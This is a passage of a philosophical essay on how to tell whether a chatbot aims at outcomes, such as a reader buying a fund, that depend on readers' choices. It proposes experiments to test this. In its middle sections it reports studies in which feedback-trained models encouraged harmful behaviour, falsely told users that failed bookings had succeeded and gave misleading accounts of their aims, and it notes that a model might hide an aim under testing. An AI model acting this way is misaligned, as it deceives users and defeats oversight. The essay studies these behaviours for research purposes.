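Anyone who says this has given up premise 3, because a choice would then block a desire only when nobody could foresee it. Whether a model can foresee readers' choices is a question for experiments, but training on text alone doesn't rule it out. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained separate programs, called *probes*, to read the model's internal activity, and the probes identified whether each square was black, white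 or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. The model had learned something about the board as well as the moves. A reader is much harder to represent than a board, but text written by people contains many examples of how they respond to advice.

The remaining reply is that a speaker may want only to persuade. This is implausible for the general, who would be furious if his volunteers agreed that the hill was vital but stayed in their tents. It is more plausible for a chatbot. Frankish grants models only one desire, to play the chat game. That desire is even narrower than wanting to persuade, and it fits fairly well with how companies train chatbots. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, people or other AI systems rate a model's responses for quality, and training then makes highly rated responses more likely. A rater can judge a recommendation of F without anyone buying F.

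But this possibility doesn't depend on the reader's freedom. If the chatbot's output went straight to a broker's computer, the model might still want only to write a well-formed order. And wanting to persuade doesn't exclude wanting the purchase, since people often want one thing as a means to another. We could separate the two by looking at cases where the woman is persuaded but can't buy, such as when the fund's website is down. A chatbot that wanted only to convince her would have nothing more to do, while one that wanted her to buy F would suggest telephoning.

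### Too many outcomes

If a chatbot can want outcomes that depend on readers' choices, we need some other way to tell which outcomes it wants. When the woman buys F, the fund collects a fee, and its manager puts the money towards a boat. Her sister, who had recommended a different fund, stops speaking to her. The chatbot's text contributed to all of this, but it would be absurd to conclude that the chatbot wanted the boat or the quarrel.

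Grant and Phillips-Brown show how easily a careless principle can lead us to attribute wants that nobody has. Suppose people were disposed to bring about any outcome that would satisfy one of their desires. Drinking fresh milk and poisoning her mother would satisfy Millie's desire for fresh milk, so she would be disposed to do both. Grant and Phillips-Brown avoid this by linking her disposition to exactly the possibilities that would satisfy her desire. We can use their principle to infer what a person is disposed to do from what they desire. Someone studying a chatbot has to infer what it wants from what it does, and several outcomes will usually fit the same behaviour.

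We don't need to distinguish all of these outcomes. On Stalnaker's theory, as Stanley explains, two descriptions true in exactly the same possible circumstances have the same content, so nobody could want one without wanting the other. The purchase and the fee are different outcomes even by this standard, because F could waive its fee. A good limit should help us decide which of them the chatbot wants.

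Premise 3 sets its own limit by excluding every effect that comes after a free choice. This excludes too much, as the campaigner and the paralysed man show. It also excludes too little, because many effects of text don't depend on anybody's choice. Writing the recommendation uses electricity, and reading about the risks of F may make the woman anxious. The limit gives us no reason to deny that the chatbot wanted these effects.

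*Foresight* is a better limit. If we count only what the chatbot expects to follow from its text, we can leave out the boat and probably the quarrel. A reader's choice can sometimes serve as a proxy for foresight, because people often choose for reasons the chatbot doesn't know, which makes the results hard to predict. But some free choices are easy to predict, such as switching to an identical fund with lower fees, and many events that involve no choice are hard to predict.

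Foreseeing an outcome is also different from wanting it. A woman who drives to work knows that driving wears down her tyres, but she doesn't want worn tyres. A chatbot could foresee the fee in the same way without wanting it. Conversely, a campaigner who is twenty points behind in the polls may not expect to win, but she still wants to. This is a difficulty for Smith's version as the Encyclopedia states it, because the campaigner may believe that nothing she can do is *likely* to bring about a victory.

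We could instead ask what the text would lead to if *the model's beliefs* were true, as Stalnaker does. This handles the farmer's dance, which foresight in the strict sense can't, because nobody can foresee rain that never comes. The fee is still a problem, because a chatbot that believes F charges a fee will also believe that buying F leads to the fee. It is also hard to find out what the model believes. If the chatbot recommends F, the recommendation fits equally well with wanting the woman to be rich and believing that F is a good fund, or wanting her to be poor and believing that F is worthless.

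Stalnaker has a partial answer. On his account, as Stanley explains it, a belief guides action and is also a state that, under the best conditions, a person is in only if the belief is true, and *because* it, or something that entails it, is true. So what causes a belief helps to settle what it is about. If the chatbot has an internal state that reliably tracks which funds have low fees, and this state is active when it recommends F, we have some reason to think it believes F has low fees, whatever it wants for the woman. Her choice can't help to settle what the chatbot believed when it wrote the text, because it came later and had no effect on that belief.

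Another possible limit is *selection in training*. Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, think that a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions, and not just any state that disposes someone to act. The Encyclopedia mentions a supporting example from Dennis Stampe, in which a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought makes him serve that way. On Smith's version he seems to want to double-fault, but causing double faults isn't the function of his belief.

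In people, functions of this kind may come from evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like evolution to meet a similar condition on what a model's internal states represent, though extending this to its desires is a further step. If we take that step, we should ask which effects explain why training kept a tendency. When raters score replies, that effect may be their approval. But if a company trains a chatbot on sales records, so that replies followed by a purchase become more common, training selects for purchases even though each one depends on a customer's choice. So whether an effect depends on a reader's choice doesn't settle whether training selected for it.

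This limit probably excludes too much. The Encyclopedia's example of an acquired desire is Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win for its own sake. If a user asks a chatbot to help her sell a canoe, it might also acquire that aim during the conversation, although training selected at most for a general readiness to help. Selection can also fail to rule out the fee. If every sale in the company's records earned the fund a fee, training favoured replies that led to fees as much as replies that led to purchases.

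*Adaptive control* means changing what one does as circumstances change so that the same outcome still results. By this test, the driver isn't trying to wear out her tyres, because if she bought tyres that never wore out, she wouldn't look for a rougher road. If F stops charging a fee and the chatbot recommends it just as strongly, the chatbot probably wasn't aiming for the fee. If it instead starts recommending whichever fund charges the most, it probably was.

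By itself, this limit excludes too little, because a thermostat also adjusts what it does to keep a room at a set temperature, and few people think it wants the room to be warm. Adding Stalnaker's clause about beliefs to adaptive control would exclude most thermostats. If applied carelessly, the limit can also exclude too much. Millie wants milk, even though she isn't prepared to get it by every available means. Grant and Phillips-Brown contrast her with Portia, who is disposed to buy a Porsche but doesn't, because she also wants to avoid financial ruin. So if a chatbot refuses to lie to get the woman to buy F, there are at least three possible explanations. It may want the purchase but want to be honest more, as Portia wants a Porsche but wants to stay solvent. It may want only an informed purchase, as Millie wants only fresh milk. Or it may not want the purchase at all.

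The reader's choice is a poor substitute for adaptive control, because readers who make up their own minds give a persuader the most to adapt to. They ask questions, raise objections and change the subject. A chatbot's control usually ends when the conversation ends. Once the woman has logged off, the chatbot can't answer her doubts, whether she then buys F freely or a bullying husband makes her buy it.

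### Theories that don't define desire by action

Some philosophers think that premise 1 is wrong however we interpret "bring about". According to Lauria and Deonna, the main "dogma" about desire is that desires are essentially motivations. Warren Quinn challenged this idea by imagining a man disposed to switch on every radio he comes across. The man doesn't want to hear music, and he sees nothing good about turning radios on. Quinn thought that, despite his disposition, the man had no desire to turn them on. A chatbot that recommends F whenever anyone mentions savings might be like him.

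Philosophers who agree with Quinn often think that to desire something is for it to seem good. Others, including Lauria, think that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker deny that a desire must involve any such evaluation. They suggest that the radio man lacks a wider set of dispositions, such as a disposition to make long-term plans.

Pleasure is central to some other theories. Galen Strawson argued that creatures unable to act at all could still have desires, because some things would please them and others wouldn't. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of a 2025 book, distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goals, which many philosophers confuse with them. If he is right, a model could have the goal of selling F without having a desire of that kind. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use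 representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a chatbot's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it, so it might have no desires on Schroeder's theory, however many people it persuaded.

There are also desires that action can't serve. In one of Schroeder's examples, someone wants a committee to decide in his favour regardless of what he does. He seems to want this outcome even though he isn't trying to influence the decision. A defender of the action-based theory can call this a mere wish, or say that he is disposed to act in a way that a reasonable person probably wouldn't.

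On most of these alternatives, the path from a text to an outcome isn't directly relevant to what the model wants. But a reader's purchase wouldn't be direct evidence of a desire either, since we can learn little from it about whether anything seemed good or pleasant to the model. Holistic theories depart less from premise 1. On these theories, someone desires a thing if they show enough of the usual signs, including being disposed to bring it about, taking pleasure in it, thinking it good and paying attention to reasons for it. A model that never brought anything about in Hart and Honoré's sense would lack one of these signs but could still have a desire if it showed enough of the others.

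## Telling a model's aims from its readers' aims

The woman's own aims are enough to explain why she bought F, so her purchase is poor evidence that the chatbot aimed to get her to buy it.

The same problem arises with people. If a customer comes in wanting fish and orders it after the waiter recommends it, we learn almost nothing about whether the waiter wanted to sell fish. But suppose the customer wanted steak, and orders fish after the waiter tells him that it is cheaper and, when that doesn't work, that the steak is tough. We would start to wonder whether the waiter wanted to sell fish, perhaps because the kitchen had too much left. The customer chooses freely in both cases, but what he wanted when he sat down is enough to explain his order only in the first.

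### How readers' aims get into the text

A reader usually writes the prompt herself, so her aims can shape the text as well as her decision. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the desires we might attribute to an AI agent as "parasitic on explicit instructions" from its user. If the woman writes that she has mostly settled on F and wants help explaining her choice to her sister, the chatbot will probably write a good case for F. Reading it may remove her last doubts, but arguing for F was her idea.

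This makes persistence poor evidence by itself. A coding agent that rewrites a program until it passes every test is clearly working towards a goal, but the user gave it that goal. The agent might still have an aim, just as a campaigner hired to pursue someone else's goal may come to want the victory badly. But the instruction already explains what the agent does, so to find out whether it also has an aim, we have to change the instruction and see what stays the same. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest doing this with games, by varying the prompts and checking whether a model's plans stay the same.

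### Adjusting to resistance

Adaptive control offers a way round the problem. The psychologist Fritz Heider thought it was central to how people recognise intentions. In his 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, he called it *equifinality*, meaning that the means vary with the circumstances while the end stays the same. Stones falling down a mountain don't change course when a climber takes shelter, but a person determined to hit the climber with a stone will walk round the shelter.

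The philosopher James Woodward describes a related feature of causal relations, which are more *stable*, or robust, if they hold in a wider range of background circumstances. Shooting someone in the heart will kill them in almost any circumstances, but a shot in the leg is less certain to. Changing the means to suit the circumstances is one way to make an outcome robust.

*Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado, Woodward and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on whether robustness affects judgements of responsibility. In one experiment, 20 students read about job candidates facing an exam on either algorithms or cryptography. Candidates who spent three days studying both topics had a 50% chance of passing whichever came up. Those who spent three days on one topic had a 70% chance if it came up and a 30% chance if it didn't, which also averages 50%. Other candidates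 studied for five days and had better odds. The exam was on cryptography. Participants gave successful candidates who had studied both topics an average responsibility rating of 70 out of 100, compared with 53 for those who had studied only cryptography.

In a follow-up, some participants instead rated how far the studying had *caused* the pass, and the order reversed. Candidates who had studied only cryptography averaged 76, and those who had studied both topics averaged 64. Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people judging responsibility take the candidate's point of view before the exam, while people judging causes consider what actually came up in it.

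The candidate's point of view is more useful for working out aims, because a model's aim in writing a reply can't depend on which reader happened to receive it. But participants already knew that the candidates wanted to pass, so the experiment shows only that people care about robustness when they assign responsibility. It doesn't show that they infer aims from robustness, or that they would be right to.

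### Three groups of readers

In an invented example, a chatbot talks about savings to three groups of 100 people. Keen readers already want a fund like F, hesitant readers are afraid of losing money, and reluctant readers plan to leave their savings in the bank. The table shows how many buy F if the chatbot gives everyone the same text, and how many buy it if it adjusts the text to each group.

| Readers | Same text for everyone | Text adjusted to each group |
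|---|---|---|
| Keen | 60% | 60% |
| Hesitant | 10% | 50% |
| Reluctant | 0% | 40% |
| All | 23% | 50% |

Adjusting the text raises purchases from 70 to 150, and none of the 80 extra buyers wanted a fund like F beforehand. All 150 may have chosen freely, deliberately and with full information.

The strength of a single purchase as evidence that the chatbot was adjusting its text depends heavily on what the buyer wanted beforehand, even when all the buyers choose equally freely. A keen reader is equally likely to buy whether or not the chatbot was adjusting its text, so that purchase is no evidence either way. A hesitant reader is five times as likely to buy if it was, and a reluctant reader would buy only if it was. If we don't know which group a buyer belongs to, the purchase is about twice as likely with adjustment as without it.

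However, a leaflet might persuade half of every group with the same words. A chatbot that rewrites its case for each reader shows more sign of an aim than the leaflet does, even if it sells nothing. The best evidence of an aim is therefore how the text changes from reader to reader, which we can examine before anyone buys anything. This fits Stalnaker's definition, which doesn't require the model to succeed.

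The readers want different things, so if the chatbot writes differently for each group and every version still leads towards F, the readers' wishes can't explain why. This suggests that the chatbot has an aim of its own, although an instruction to sell F could also explain it.

A chatbot might instead adjust to what each reader wants, helping keen readers buy F, showing hesitant readers something safer and finding reluctant readers a better savings account. Its sales of F might be 60%, 10% and 0%, the same as with the fixed text, so those sales alone wouldn't reveal the adjustment. But the share of readers who got what they came for might be 60% in every group, which would suggest that the chatbot was trying to help its readers, or perhaps to please them. To find an aim, we have to compare several possible outcomes and see which one the chatbot keeps steady as its readers change.

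### Experiments on persuasion

Recent experiments show that models can shift the views of people who start out opposed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

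The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

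Since these participants opposed the policy at first, their earlier wishes can't explain why they came to support it. But the experimenters had told the AI systems what to argue for and how, so the results show what models can do with an aim that someone else gives them. The debaters' success is also weak evidence that they cared about the policies they argued for. They could win prizes, and they had helped to choose policies they expected to argue for well, which weren't necessarily policies they believed in.

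It is also unclear how much of the AI systems' success came from adjusting to individuals. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 people. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Responding to the reader may explain some of this advantage, but giving models personal information, such as why the participant held a view, never added more than one percentage point. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, so conversations may also have been more persuasive because they have room for more claims than a short message.

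The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. A cleaner test of adjustment would show some readers replies a model had written for somebody else, so that they saw just as many claims but none chosen in response to their own objections.

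### Training on readers' reactions

Training experiments can show how a model might learn to steer readers without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its behaviour looks inconsistent as an attempt to get people to take drugs but consistent as an attempt to win approval, because it gave each kind of user whatever that user would rate highly.

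In another setting, ratings depended on what the user chose to do. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows that training can favour text because of what it leads a reader to choose. The choice mattered only because it affected the ratings. If users who avoided smoking had given the higher ratings, training would presumably have favoured text that discouraged it.

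In a third setting, a tool for booking tickets failed, and users gave bad ratings if the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues filtered such lies out of the training data, the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This resembles Heider's equifinality, since the model found a second way to avoid a bad rating when the first was removed. But the change happened over many rounds of training, so it doesn't show that a trained model would switch methods within a conversation.

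Williams and colleagues also let one model write out its reasoning before replying. Even when it encouraged harmful behaviour, it almost always wrote that it had the user's well-being in mind. A model's own account of its aims may therefore be a poor guide to what it was trained to achieve.

Ratings later analysed by Sharma and colleagues suggest that real people, too, can reward conversations that might mislead them. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used changes in people's opinions instead of approval, training a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, a persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points.

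A change of opinion is closer to a purchase than a thumbs-up is, because people can like a reply and still ignore its advice. But the experimenters still chose the opinion. It is also hard to say which part of the system would have the aim. The persuading model wrote no differently from before, and another model discarded its weaker drafts. That selection may have made the text more persuasive without the persuading model aiming to change anyone's opinion.

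### Offering models what they prefer

We can look for a model's aims without relying on what readers do, by offering the model something it seems to want and seeing whether it tries harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough that the resulting rankings predicted 94% of further choices.

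Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. It was told that if its entry won, "the sponsor will fund the following", followed by an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Three AI judges compared the two versions of each piece without knowing which outcome each was written for. Across 8,400 pairs, the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

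The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to make a great effort, that version won 76.8% of the time. So the models chose consistently between outcomes but didn't try harder for the ones they chose. That is a reason to doubt that they wanted those outcomes much, just as we would doubt a person who said she would love a Porsche but wouldn't work an extra hour to get one.

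The promised outcomes also depended on other people's choices. The judges would have to pick the model's entry, and then the sponsor, who stands in for the experimenter, would have to decide to pay. On the strong version of the intervening-choice argument, the experiment could never have produced evidence that a model wanted these outcomes, even if the preferred outcome had won 90% of the time. That is hard to accept, since people often put effort into winning prizes that depend on a judge's free decision.

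The sponsor's choice also matters because a model that didn't believe in the sponsor would have no reason to try harder, however much it wanted the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman have some evidence that the models took such promises into account. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the model's work beat work from a prompt that mentioned no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. This evidence isn't conclusive, because safety training may have taught the models to react badly to harmful requests whether or not they believed them.

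### What else could look like an aim

Instructions are the easiest rival explanation to remove, because an experimenter can take them out. Two others would remain.

One possible explanation is that the model is imitating salespeople, since the text models learn from includes many examples of them answering objections. It could offer a fresh argument for every doubt without being disposed to bring about a sale, just as an author can write a convincing salesman. To tell imitation from an aim, we could give the model information that ordinary sales writing doesn't reflect. Suppose we tell it that reluctant readers buy F most often after a two-sentence reply that doesn't praise F. A model that only imitated salespeople would probably go on praising F, while one disposed to bring about the sale would have a reason to stop.

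The other possible aim is approval. If raters liked persuasive replies during training, a model might argue strongly for F because such replies used to score well. In that case, it would not be aiming to get anyone to buy F. We can tell the two aims apart only when the reply readers like differs from the one that leads them to buy.

### A test

A suitable test would have a model write a reply about savings, tell it how similar readers had responded to that reply, and ask it to write another. The experimenters would vary three things:

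- **The readers' wishes.** They are keen, hesitant or reluctant.
- **The instructions.** They tell the model to sell F, to help the reader or simply to answer the question.
- **The information about readers' choices.** The model learns nothing, or that readers liked the reply but few bought F, or that most bought F but disliked the reply.

This gives 27 combinations. The experimenters should also vary the wording, for example by replacing "savings" with "nest egg", so that they don't mistake a reaction to one phrase for an aim. People who didn't know which combination they were looking at would then judge what each new reply was likely to achieve.

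The most revealing cases are those where readers are reluctant and the model hasn't been told to sell. The table shows what to expect from models with different aims.

| What the model wants | Readers liked the reply but few bought F | Readers bought F but disliked the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of F | Tries a new case for F | Keeps its case for F |
| Approval | Keeps the reply | Writes something more pleasing |
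| Readers to get what they want | Keeps helping them save at the bank | Steers them back towards the bank |

A model that argued for F only because of an instruction would behave as the first row describes only when told to sell. In some cases, the experimenters could also tell the model that a program would buy F automatically after reading its reply. If the model worked just as hard for the purchase when a person had to decide whether to buy, this would suggest that it was aiming at the purchase in both cases.

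Inventing the reports about readers would avoid risking anyone's savings, but the model would have to believe them, as with Zhou and Ackerman's sponsor. A model that suspected a test might also hide an aim it would pursue with real customers.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) makes a general case for studying models through their behaviour. Many researchers look for a model's beliefs and desires in its internal activity, but Friedman and Duede think current methods are too coarse. For example, a probe might find a state that seems to represent a claim as true, but the model might believe the claim or merely accept it for practical purposes, as a lawyer accepts that a client is innocent. Philosophers tell belief from acceptance by checking whether an attitude changes when the practical stakes do, which requires watching behaviour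 in different situations.

The same difficulty applies to desire. An internal state that is active whenever a chatbot recommends F might represent a wish that F sells, a prediction that it will, or an instruction to sell it. These should produce different behaviour when the instructions and the readers change.

Friedman and Duede list four things researchers can vary: a model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use and the earlier text available to it. They also recommend *severe tests*, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Ten thousand purchases by keen readers would be a very mild test of whether a model aimed to sell F, because those readers might well have bought F anyway. A much more severe test would be whether the model kept giving reluctant readers new arguments when it had not been instructed to and doing so lost their approval.

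Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about internal evidence, and the two approaches could complement each other. If a model behaved well only because it had noticed it was being tested, its behaviour would mislead us, but its internal activity might reveal the reason. Friedman and Duede accept that such methods have a place. They also think researchers can learn what they need to know about a model's behaviour without settling whether it has desires.

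They add that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. A model that steers reluctant savers towards F might never mention F when someone asks for help planning a wedding, even if the couple have money to invest. A test about savings would support a claim about the model's aims when it gives savings advice, but a claim about its general aims would need tests in many other settings.
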